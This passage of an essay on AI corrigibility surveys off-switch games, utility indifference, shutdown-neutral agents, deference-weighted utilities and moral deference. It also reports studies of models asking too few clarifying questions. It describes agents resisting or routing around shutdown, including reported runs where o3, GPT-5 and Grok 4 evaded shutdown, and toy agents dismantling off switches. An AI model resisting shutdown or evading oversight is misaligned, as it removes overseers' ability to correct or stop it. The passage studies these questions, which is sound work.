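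Models acted too soon in 10.6% of runs when the ambiguous items stood largely alone, but in 76.1% when the items belonged to a thread, a recurring series or a set of linked tickets. Only eight tasks involved linked items, so a few quirks in their design could have affected the result. Still, every one of these requests was ambiguous, and a wrong guess can spread furthest in linked records. An agent that weighed its doubts against the stakes would have asked more often in these cases, if it had noticed the ambiguity.

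*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two earlier tests with similar results. In one, ten models consistently asked too few questions, increasingly so as conversations grew longer. In the other, agents tended to make up missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests three skills separately in coding agents: detecting that an instruction is incomplete, asking a well-aimed question, and making good use of the answer.

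### Noticing ambiguity and acting on it

A model might fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, or because noticing it has no effect on what it does. Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They put 1,000 factual questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all ten of which are now well out of date. Of the questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

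When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were just given the questions, they nearly always answered instead of asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models slightly less likely to ask.

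The word "knowing" in the paper's title may be too generous, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Suppose a model is right about 70% of the ambiguous questions and 40% of the clear ones. It then calls 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 60% of the clear ones, so its judgement is only weak evidence of whether a question is ambiguous. Even weak evidence should have some effect on an agent that acts on its beliefs. These models' judgements had almost no effect on their behaviour, so the two seem to be largely separate.

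Su and Cardie attribute the models' failure to ask to training that rewards confident, helpful answers, and suggest rewarding models for admitting uncertainty. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation. The models also faced no penalty for answering the wrong interpretation of a trivia question, so failing to ask was less serious than it would be before sending an email.

Asking more questions is not always better. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people don't usually ask for clarification when language is ambiguous. In most of these cases the speaker seemed to be vague on purpose to save time, so asking may often have had little use, though the researchers didn't test this. When people did ask, they often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. The language models didn't do this, though models designed to reason step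 by step asked more questions than the others. Acting first makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo, as in the study's building game, but not when they are hard to undo, as with an email to a client.

A good test of whether an agent asks at the right times has to include clear instructions as well as vague ones. An agent that always asks would catch every vague instruction, but it would waste the user's time on every clear one. *AgentAbstain* pairs each case where an agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right choice between asking and answering in 83.95% of all cases. Agents trained with other methods asked at similar rates but were much worse at judging when to ask.

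None of these measures shows whether a model is calibrated about what people want. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether a model acted, and Su and Cardie record whether it called a question ambiguous, so neither provides a probability to compare with outcomes. Testing calibration would mean collecting a model's probabilities for what many different people want, then finding out what they actually want. For moral judgements, researchers would first have to choose a standard to score the model against, which raises the difficulties described above.

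### What developers report

Anthropic's own figures for Claude Code, its coding agent, look more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that, on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog summary by Cosmic, a software vendor. The sample was 500,000 interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's captions as reproduced by MarketNews. Anthropic has since released newer models.

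An agent that followed the theory would also ask more as tasks became more complex, because it would usually be less sure what the user wanted. But the figures don't show whether Claude's questions were worth asking, or how often it should have asked and didn't. The comparison with interruptions also depends on how closely users are watching, since those who watch less closely will interrupt less often, however well the agent is doing. The Decoder notes that experienced users let Claude work alone and step in when something goes wrong, intervening in fewer than 10% of steps.

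### Asking because unsure and asking because trained to

Suppose an agent's training subtracts 2 points for each question and 50 for each unwelcome hotel booking, and that the user always answers correctly. Over many trials, the agent will learn to ask about the kinds of booking that are unwelcome more than 4% of the time, since 4% of 50 is 2. Robbie would ask about the same bookings by calculating Δ, so an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart by their behavior.

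Robbie and the trained agent would behave differently if the circumstances changed. Suppose Harriet goes on holiday and leaves a colleague who knows nothing about her tastes to answer for her. Robbie would realise that the colleague's answers are no better than chance and stop asking. The trained agent would probably continue, because asking about such bookings had always helped. Now suppose Harriet asks about swapping houses with a stranger, which never came up in training. Robbie will ask if its prior is broad enough. Whether the trained agent asks depends on how its training happens to generalise.

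Overman and Bayati trained two language models with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as its overseer, on tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Both models learned from a shared reward that penalised safety violations, asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati report that the agent learned to ask mainly at risky points and that violations fell.

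In a simpler version, the agent crosses a grid that contains lava. The overseer doesn't know where the agent is going and, when asked, picks at random among the moves that avoid the lava. The agent still learns to ask near the lava, because asking there avoids the penalty. Overman and Bayati say they replaced the fixed uncertainty about preferences in the off-switch game with learning from experience. The agent's behaviour therefore comes from the penalties its designers chose, and doesn't require the agent to be unsure what the overseer wants.

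The evidence on language models fits this second kind of asking better. Training strongly affects how often a model asks, as the *CLEAT* results show, while whether the model says a question is ambiguous hardly affects whether it asks. A cleaner test would keep the request the same and vary what the user could tell the agent. If a model asked just as often when the user had said she didn't know the answer either, its questions would not be a way of finding out what she wanted.

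### Are settled goals the usual case?

Aaron Kingsley Clark, in *The Veto Variable*, goes further and conjectures that agents usually have settled goals, meaning that they expect nothing useful from human intervention, neither information about their goals nor correction of their mistakes. He calls this claim "a *conjecture*, not a result", and says that existing results don't show whether it or one of its rivals is correct.

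Clark's first reason is that an agent can be uncertain about its objective only if its designers represent the objective as something unknown, as CIRL does. Current training optimises behaviour against fixed stand-ins for what people want. Clark rejects the reply that a capable agent would doubt its goals because it would know that people gave it them. He argues that knowing where a goal came from doesn't give the agent a reason to revise it, unless the goal is to do whatever its designers intended. His second reason is that, in the cases he surveys, agents pursue these fixed stand-ins and don't gradually become more certain of their goals.

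Clark acknowledges that the first reason covers only half of his definition. Training on human feedback consists largely of people catching a model's mistakes, so it could teach an agent to expect useful correction even if the agent never doubts its goal. He also describes a rival view from Christiano, who thinks corrigibility may be stable once an agent is close to it, because such an agent would help correct its remaining errors. Training that rewards deference could then lead agents towards corrigibility. Clark grants that differences between models seem to depend more on the details of their training than on their capability, which makes it harder to defend a claim about what happens by default.

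Training a network with a fixed reward doesn't imply that the finished network has a fixed goal, or any single goal. Neth's concession applies here too. An agent that treats its goal as settled still weighs interventions by their expected effect on that goal, and nothing in the architecture shows that language models do this.

The studies of clarification can't settle the question either, because they measure doubt about what a person means, and a trained model can have that doubt without being unsure of its own objective. In an assistance game the two kinds of doubt are the same, since the agent's objective is to give Harriet what she wants. But a trained model might always ask which of Alice's two emails to forward while whatever aims its training gave it remained completely fixed. Its questions would then be no evidence that it would accept being told to stop when it was sure of its plan.

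## Deference that does not depend on the agent's doubt

If Robbie is certain that a booking is good for Harriet, value uncertainty gives it no reason to stop when she says no. A designer who wants Robbie to stop anyway needs to give it a reason that doesn't depend on what it thinks of the booking.

### A hard-coded response

In the game where a sign error made an agent ignore shutdown orders, Carey also tested the simplest version of this idea. He hard-coded the agent to obey any shutdown order but otherwise let it choose its own actions. The person can then always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. There is a 90% chance that the agent is sound, in which case it takes the safe action for a payoff of 1. A faulty agent takes the risky action and then shuts down, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is therefore 0.9, whereas without the hard-coded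 rule the person could not raise it above 0.

She does even better by recommending the risky action when θ, the parameter that only she knows, is 0. Both agents then earn 2, and the average rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Without the hard-coding, the same recommendations gave −1.05.

The faulty agent is as confident as before, but it knows that it must now obey a shutdown order. It can still choose whether to enter the state where the shutdown button works, and Carey next gives it a route to the same outcome that avoids that state. The agent still expects any shutdown order to be a mistake, and the detour removes that risk at no loss to the agent, so it takes the detour. The person again loses 50 in the same 5% of games, and the average falls back below 0.

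### Paying the agent to be indifferent

A designer could remove the incentive to take the detour by giving the agent a large fixed reward for shutting down, but the sound agent would then also prefer shutting down to doing anything useful. Both agents would shut down, and the game would be worth 0.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a subtler reward in 2010, which he called utility indifference. An agent that is shut down receives the utility it expected from carrying on. If Robbie values its plan at 40 and Harriet switches it off, the shutdown is also worth 40 to Robbie. Robbie then gains nothing by stopping her from pressing the button or by provoking her to press it.

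Carey shows that a small change can upset this balance. Suppose Robbie's plan is worth 40 if it leaves the button in place, and getting around the button would waste 0.1 in effort. The plan would then be worth 39.9 if Robbie got around the button, so Robbie leaves it alone. But if Robbie can take the button apart and use the pieces for something worth 0.1, the plan is worth 40.1, and Robbie does it. Carey considers this case just as realistic. The same arithmetic applies if Robbie is deciding whether to build a helper that has no button.

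A designer could instead adjust the reward so that Robbie is exactly indifferent between the routes. Nothing would then determine which one it chose. Harriet could break the ties, but a tie would arise whenever an action affected the chance of a shutdown, and Robbie would have to refer all those decisions to her. Carey says this undermines the reason for giving an agent autonomy, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

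Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers could check line by line. The module must be able to override the agent, and the agent must have a slight incentive to keep it and none to remove, damage or ignore it. These properties must hold even if the agent's prior, reward function and list of possible actions are wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework, but he doesn't supply one.

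### Ranking deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five utility functions and adds them with very different weights. From heaviest to lightest, they reward deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The deference function is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for an answer, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off. This value doesn't depend on whether the proposal is good.

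Suppose that every booking is worth between −50 and 50 to Harriet. Weights of 400 for deference, 230 for the switch, 220 for truth, 210 for side effects and 1 for the task satisfy Nayebi's conditions, assuming that the mildest side effect counts half as much as the worst. Robbie gains 800 on deference by waiting instead of acting. It could lose at most 440 on truth, 210 on side effects and 100 on the task, a total of 750. So Robbie waits, even if it is certain that the booking is worth 50 and that Harriet will refuse it.

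Nayebi notes that this holds however often the human errs and whatever each side knows, so it avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found. But the agent also defers when deferring is a bad idea. A self-driving car built this way would show the toddler its off switch. In the File Deletion Game, the agent would always ask. If it can't tell the human which code it has, always asking is worth 1, compared with 7/4 for the best arrangement.

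The weights work only because the task has a maximum value. If a programming error let Robbie value a booking at 1,000, the 800 for deference would no longer be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoids this by giving deference absolute priority. The paper argues that whether Harriet prefers Robbie on or off depends on what she has just told it. If evading her order is never to be acceptable, the difference in value between obeying and evading must be infinitely larger than any difference in how well the task goes. The paper's agent therefore compares options on shutdown first and considers the task only to break a tie. Taken literally, this means the agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of missing a shutdown order by one in a billion.

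A designer also has to train these priorities into a network, which will learn them imperfectly. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent fails to defer, lies or causes harmful side effects, and the limit grows in proportion to the error in what the network has learned. Even if the network's only mistake is to misjudge the deference function by 0.1 in some situation, on a scale from −1 to 1, the limit is above 80%. This is true whichever permitted weights the designer picks, because a larger weight also magnifies the error. Actual failures could be far rarer. But the formula uses the largest error in any possible situation, and the error may be large when the agent is ordered to stop while sure it is right, because that situation may be rare in training. Nayebi accepts that covering enough situations in training is the main challenge left.

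### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether an agent could have no preference about when it shuts down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Under six conditions, such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. According to another of his theorems, an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

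One of the six conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. David Thorstad's argument about shutdown requests in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, described earlier, is an objection to this condition. Thornley argues that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train reliably.

Thornley's own solution uses what he calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that a small gain on one side doesn't change. If Robbie were indifferent between two outcomes, a gain of 0.1 on one side would settle the choice, as in Carey's example. A five-euro discount didn't help Harriet decide between the room near the venue and the savings, so she had a preferential gap between them. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

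Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, counting up to shutdown. Suppose such an agent cares only about paperclips, and knows that people want to switch it off. It can allow this or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
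|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time before shutdown. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. People can therefore switch it off even though it is certain of its goal and the goal is bad.

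Thornley compares the agent to a customye whose free ice cream flavour is decided by the spin of a wheel. If she doesn't prefer any flavour to any other, she won't pay the seller to rig the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one won't spend resources to make the long one more likely. Thornley calls this property neutrality. A neutral agent can still plan ahead. With further assumptions, Thornley shows that it will judge each option by adding up its utility for each possible run length, ignoring how probable each length is. Suppose it can earn its user one dollar now, or three dollars later if it is still running. Taking the dollar now earns 1 in a short run and 1 in a long run, for a total of 2. Waiting earns 0 in a short run and 3 in a long run, for a total of 3, so the agent waits.

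The argument for shutdown works only if resisting leaves the agent worse off, however long it runs before being shut down. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resisting uses up time and energy. But an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that was the most convenient place. Incomplete preferences would not prevent this, or the similar case of Carey's agent that found a use for the button's parts. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by accident.

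The case is harder if surviving a shutdown attempt would show the agent how powerful it is. Suppose it expects 10 paperclips in total if it resists and survives. The totals are then 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown and 0 + 10 = 10 for resisting, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power. If the agent expects 11 paperclips in that case, it will resist only slightly, which in his example raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. He expects such resistance to use few resources and be easy to see.

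Incomplete preferences have often seemed irrational because they could leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose Robbie has no preference between a hotel room and a cash refund, or between the refund and a slightly worse room in the same hotel. It could swap the first room for the refund, then the refund for the worse room, and end up with a room it likes less than the one it started with. Robbie could avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalises this defence and proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by following a certain decision rule.

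Neutrality also reduces performance. Thorstad discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral in grid games where they collect coins and can press a button to extend the game. In his example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short and the long game, and would do so even if the long one offered a thousand coins. As neutrality is defined, a household robot would not pay for maintenance that only made it last longer, unless its goals included looking after itself on request.

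### Written rules and shutdown tests

Developers of language models have published similar priorities. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model, for now, to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical judgement. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because imperfect training could give a model mistaken values without its knowing, and people can't yet check those values reliably. OpenAI's Model Spec instead limits a model to the goals that its instructions imply, which rules out adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as aims of its own.

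Models may not follow such rules. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its figure to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three models stopped resisting when told exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

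These models are no longer current, and Thorstad stresses that this was one task in which nothing harmful was at stake. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any run of an agent into a shutdown evaluation, which could widen the range of tasks. Still, the results show that the wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether a model lets people stop it. Benavoli and colleagues also note that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt.

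### What unconditional deference costs

An agent that always defers does so when it is right as well as when it is wrong. In the earlier example, Robbie valued every booking at 50 when a few were really worth −30, and always asking was better once those few made up more than about one booking in sixty. That assumed that Harriet errs only 1% of the time. If she errs 10% of the time, asking her loses 5 on average when Robbie is right and saves 27 when it is wrong, so the threshold is much higher:

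| How often Harriet errs | How often Robbie must be wrong for always asking to be better |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 41.7% |

A designer who makes Robbie defer unconditionally is betting that Robbie is wrong more often than the figure in the right-hand column. The table counts all of Robbie's mistakes as equally bad. If some would be catastrophic, the designer should accept many more needless refusals.

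Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. In his example, an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent proposes the action, gets approval and does harm. An agent that disables its off switch and then does something slightly useful is beneficial but not corrigible.

Nayebi needs two more assumptions to show that his agent benefits people. The overseer must stop the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than switching off, and switching off must not be harmful on average. The first assumption fails if Harriet approves every proposal from her phone during meetings, and the second fails if Robbie stops halfway through cooking dinner with the gas on. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because shutting down on request isn't always desirable.

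Nayebi extends the result to many rounds of interaction, but his guarantee of benefit then applies only if the agent already does the task perfectly. It requires the average result in every round to be at least as good as the best possible result in any round.

An agent that always defers can also influence the answer it gets. Once Nayebi's agent has met its other obligations, it picks the truthful message that leads to the best result by its own estimate of the task's value. If Robbie wrongly believes that Harriet would love the hotel above the nightclub, it has a reason to tell her that the room is cheap and five minutes from the venue, and to leave out the nightclub. Everything it tells her is true, and it waits for her approval before booking. Nayebi recognises that a truthful message can omit crucial information, which is why his agent also has to avoid irreversible side effects. That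 requirement would limit the damage from a dangerous plan, but it wouldn't prevent Harriet from approving a hotel she won't like.

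## Is calibrated doubt a form of good judgement?

If a fixed priority makes Robbie defer every time, it never has to judge when deferring is wise. Designers who want a more useful agent have to let it choose which decisions to bring to Harriet, and then its deference is only as good as its choices. One argument holds that choosing well takes much of the knowledge that deference was supposed to make unnecessary:

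1. An agent defers well if it lets the human decide when her decision would turn out better than its own, and otherwise gets on with the work.
2. To pick out those cases, it needs sound estimates of how likely it is to be wrong, how likely she is to be wrong, and how much a mistake would matter.
3. Sound estimates of these things depend on a sound grasp of what is valuable.
4. Therefore, an agent that defers well already has part of the grasp of values that deference was meant to replace.

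Neth argues that designers must still worry about the agent's prior once people can make mistakes. This is a narrower version of the argument here, since it concerns one game, while the premises above extend it to any agent that chooses when to ask.

### What a keepsake is worth

Suppose Harriet asks Robbie to clear out a wardrobe with a worn coat at the back. Throwing out an unwanted coat is worth 5 to her because it frees up space. About one old coat in a hundred is a keepsake, and this one belonged to her late mother. If Robbie asks about the coat, Harriet loses 1 from the interruption, and she always answers correctly.

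If Robbie values a lost keepsake at the price of a replacement, say 20, then throwing out the coat without asking is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 20 = 4.75. Asking is worth 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95, so Robbie throws it out. If Robbie understands that the loss would be more like 500, throwing it out is worth −0.05. Asking is still worth 3.95, so Robbie asks. Robbie is perfectly calibrated in both cases about how many old coats are keepsakes, but only in the second does it understand how much a keepsake can mean to someone.

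The same understanding affects Robbie's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Someone who knows why people keep their parents' things would think a forty-year-old coat, two sizes too big for Harriet, has much more than a 1% chance of being a keepsake. An agent without that understanding would see no reason to treat it differently from any other old coat.

To estimate Harriet's error, Robbie also needs some idea of what counts as an error. People often reason badly about moral questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*. They sometimes can't defend their intuitions when asked, and their judgements about imagined cases change with the order in which they hear them. Professional philosophers are prone to this too. Suppose Harriet agrees to throw out the coat when it is the thirty-eighth item on a list of forty, but refuses when Robbie asks about it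 separately. Robbie can safely treat the first answer as the mistake, because being tired of a list is no reason to part with a coat. But suppose she refuses on the anniversary of her mother's death and agrees a month later. Grief may have clouded her judgement, or it may have reminded her what the coat meant. Robbie can't settle which by counting her answers, because a mistake is a departure from what she had reason to say.

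Designers also make a judgement about values before the agent sees any evidence. Austin Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* that assuming people have a utility function is "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". If he is right, an agent's estimates of error and stakes depend on its designers' assumptions about what values are like.

### How rough the estimates can be

The third premise requires a sound grasp of values, but an agent may need a much weaker grasp to ask a good question than to answer it. A school nurse who can't treat appendicitis can still recognise a stomach ache that needs a hospital.

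The hotel figures support this up to a point. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. With Russell's range of −40 to 60, the expected loss from booking is 8, and Robbie would still rightly ask if it underestimated that loss by a factor of 40. With the more confident range of −10 to 90, the expected loss is 0.5, and Robbie would stop asking if it underestimated that by a fifth. A rough sense of the stakes is therefore enough when the agent has plenty of doubt, but when it is nearly sure, small errors in its estimates determine whether anyone checks its work.

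A more direct objection is that an agent could get its estimates from records without understanding anything. If Harriet has refused 30% of Robbie's suggestions about clothes, Robbie can use that figure for the next one. This works well for decisions that come up often and get quick answers. But someone has to choose the categories. A record for "clothes" mixes her mother's coat with a torn raincoat, and keeping a record for "things that belonged to someone she has lost" requires knowing that this category is worth tracking.

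Arbital raises the possibility, described earlier, that a disposition to accept correction has a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. An agent could presumably learn that its design may contain errors without knowing much about people. But it also has to know when to act on that thought, and Arbital's description of the danger mentions "large actions or high-impact actions". Throwing out a coat is physically a small action, and it has a high impact only for someone who values the coat.

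So the third premise still holds, but the conclusion needs a qualification. Deferring well requires some understanding of values, though usually less than acting well alone does.

### The con artist

Suppose a con artist sells Harriet a week in a villa that doesn't exist. His guesses about what his victims want are well calibrated. Of those he thinks are 80% likely to want a sea view, 80% do. He asks Harriet about her holidays, listens to the answers and changes his pitch when she hesitates. By Good's theorem, he has the same reason to learn about her as Robbie does. But he won't let her look up the address, because he would lose the sale if she learned the truth and refused.

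Someone can be calibrated about what another person wants and have no wish to give it to her. The off-switch argument excludes such agents in its first premise, which makes the human's utility the agent's only objective. The theorems assume that goodwill and show only what follows from uncertainty about what the human wants.

A private interest can stop an agent from asking even if the agent also cares about the human's interests. Suppose Robbie cares about Harriet's utility exactly as it should but also receives a commission for every booking. With Russell's range, asking her avoids an expected loss of 8 but gives up the commission in the 40% of cases where she refuses. Robbie therefore asks only if 40% of the commission is less than 8, so a commission above 20 stops it from asking. With the more confident range, asking avoids an expected loss of 0.5 and she refuses 10% of the time, so a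 commission above 5 stops it. Even when an agent's beliefs are accurate, the more confident it is in its plan, the smaller the private interest that will lead it not to ask.

The con artist also shows that the argument in premises confuses knowing what people value with valuing it on their behalf. He knows a great deal about what people value, but an agent needs both to defer well, and better predictions supply only the knowledge. Developers have to train an agent to value things on people's behalf, and a small mistake in the reward can undo this, as Laidlaw and colleagues warned about rewarding the Minecraft assistant only for its own moves.

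### Deferring to a better judge

Philosophers disagree about whether people should take moral views on someone else's word. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat, asks a friend, and simply accepts the answer. Trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer seems fine, but many philosophers think there is something odd about trusting the friend on whether eating them is wrong.

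David Enoch thinks such trust is often right. In *A defense of moral deference* (2014), he argues that everyone has a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If a friend is more likely to get the answer right, deferring to her lowers that risk, so it can be admirable and even required. Suppose Harriet gets a certain kind of moral question right 70% of the time and her friend gets it right 90% of the time. By insisting on her own view, Harriet triples the risk of wronging someone, from 10% to 30%. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, has reservations about moral deference but finds this argument especially compelling, and says that refusing to defer in such cases can be reckless.

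Enoch's argument fits AI agents better than the off-switch game does in one respect, because it concerns what is right, whereas the game concerns what the human wants. But this changes whom the agent should defer to. If Harriet proposes to spend her partner's savings without telling him, she may be the authority on what she wants and a poor judge of whether to do it. Under the duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing, Robbie should defer to whoever judges such matters best. By the same reasoning, if Robbie became the more reliable judge, Harriet should defer to him. Anyone who wants humans to stay in charge of AI systems even when the systems judge better therefore needs a further reason, such as the difficulty of checking whether the agent is the better judge.

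Finding the better judge is a problem for people as well. Suppose Harriet is right about moral questions 70% of the time on her own, and has two friends, one who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 40% of the time. If she picks the better adviser 60% of the time and follows the advice, she is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the time, the same as before. She gains from deferring only if she picks the better adviser more than 60% of the time. Hills thinks this difficulty is real but easy to exaggerate, since Harriet doesn't need an adviser who is right about every moral question, only one with the experience and judgement to be right about this one. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, attribute all the unease about moral deference to cases where the other person is no better placed to judge. When two equally reliable people disagree, accuracy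 alone gives neither a reason to defer to the other.

Hills also describes a case from the philosopher Karen Jones that comes close to what designers want from an agent. Peter is committed to avoiding sexism and racism but is bad at recognising them. He can spot blatant examples, and sometimes follows an explanation of a subtler one, but he can't apply the lesson to new cases. Jones thinks that when the women he knows call someone sexist and he can't see why, he should take their word for it.

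Peter can defer without knowing which conduct is sexist, but he has to care about sexism, know that he is bad at seeing it, and realise that the women are better at it. If he didn't care, he would be another con artist, able to predict exactly what the women will object to and unmoved by it. If he didn't know that he was bad at seeing sexism, he would overrule them. Peter is therefore a good test of the argument in premises, which holds for him in the qualified form because he has a general commitment against sexism and relies on the women to judge particular cases.

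### What an answer doesn't teach

Hills's own view is that something is missing when a person relies on moral testimony, even if what she hears is true. She calls it moral understanding, meaning a grasp of why something is right or wrong. On her account, someone who understands why a claim is true can:

- follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words;
- work out the conclusion from the reasons, and the reasons from the conclusion;
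- do the same in cases that are similar but not identical.

People generally can't acquire these abilities by being told things, any more than they can learn to swim from a description. If Harriet turns down a hotel above a nightclub, Robbie learns her conclusion. An agent that records only the conclusion will avoid that address but may book a room beside a railway yard next time, while an agent that understands why she refused will avoid both.

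Hills's second reason for wanting understanding is that a right action has moral worth only if the person is responding to the reasons that make it right. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives correct change because honesty serves his business, and his action is right but has no moral worth. Hills says the same of someone who gives correct change only because she heard that it was the right thing to do. Moral worth matters less for an AI agent, because people who travel on Robbie's bookings will care much more about whether it gets the next hotel right than about whether it deserves credit for the last one.

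Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If Sliwa is right, an agent that has never lost a parent may lack something about the coat that no explanation supplies, though it could still learn to predict what bereaved people say. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) objects that Hills's kind of explanation would make ordinary methods, such as relying on intuition, look just as suspect as deferring. It adds that deferring sometimes puts a person in a better position to act well than those methods do.

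The philosopher R. J. Howell puts the objection in terms of character in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, his paper on looking up moral answers. He accepts that someone who can't easily learn a moral fact any other way should almost always defer, since otherwise she is apt to do wrong, but he thinks it would have been better if she hadn't needed to. As Hills explains Howell's view, needing to be told may show that a person lacks the feelings and attitudes that would have shown her the answer, and the belief she picks up may be unconnected to the rest of what she thinks.

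An agent's questions give designers useful evidence about the agent. Suppose Robbie asks whether it may lock a noisy guest out on a freezing night. It is right to defer, but Harriet should be alarmed that it had to ask. Hills reports a similar observation by Sliwa that some cases of moral deference between people seem odd partly because of the ignorance that comes before them, as when someone needs to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong. An overseer who only counts how often an agent asks would miss Robbie's ignorance and might record its question as a success.

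### The novice who always asks

A new assistant who checks everything with Harriet in his first week may do no harm, even though he hasn't estimated anyone's error rate. He seems to be a counterexample to the second premise.

His good behaviour depends on someone else's judgement. Whoever told him to check everything judged that Harriet knows better than he does, has time to answer, and loses little by waiting. For a novice this is usually right, but the instruction fails when any part of it stops being true, for example when a pipe has burst and she can't be reached. The novice has no way to notice that this is an exception.

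The novice also has to word his question well. Someone in a hurry will probably say yes to "Shall I throw out the old coat?" but no to "Shall I throw out the blue coat with your mother's name sewn in the collar?" He can't mention everything about every item, so he needs some idea of which details matter to Harriet's decision. Without that, she will approve the wrong things even though she can veto them.

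He also makes some decisions without noticing that they are decisions. Asked to dust the living room, he finds chess pieces scattered about a board and returns them to their starting squares, which ruins a game Harriet was playing by post with her brother. He would gladly have asked first, but it didn't occur to him that there was anything to ask.

Always asking can still be the right rule for an agent with poor judgement. Hills compares people who lack moral understanding with people who lack self-control. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not try to imitate her. Similarly, some people should use the judgement they have, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

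Knutzen adds that it matters how long the deference lasts. If someone tells you that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, there is little harm in taking their word for it today. But if their word is still your only reason for believing it in twenty years, something has gone wrong. Relying on them that long for facts about the foxes' mating habits would be fine. Knutzen says parents and teachers hope that children will come to see the moral reasons for themselves. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* likewise treats deference as a necessary part of moral education.

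Like a child, an assistance-game agent outgrows its deference, but it may do so with the wrong values. Knutzen describes a parent whose child comes home with a moral belief that is plainly false but carefully thought out. The parent may worry about the belief, but not about the child's independence of mind. That attitude is reasonable because a child has many years of argument ahead and little power to act on the mistake, but it would be a poor attitude towards an agent that can act on its conclusions immediately and prevent anyone from revising them. The comparison therefore supports letting an agent outgrow deference only as fast as people can check what it has learned.

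### Knowing one's limits

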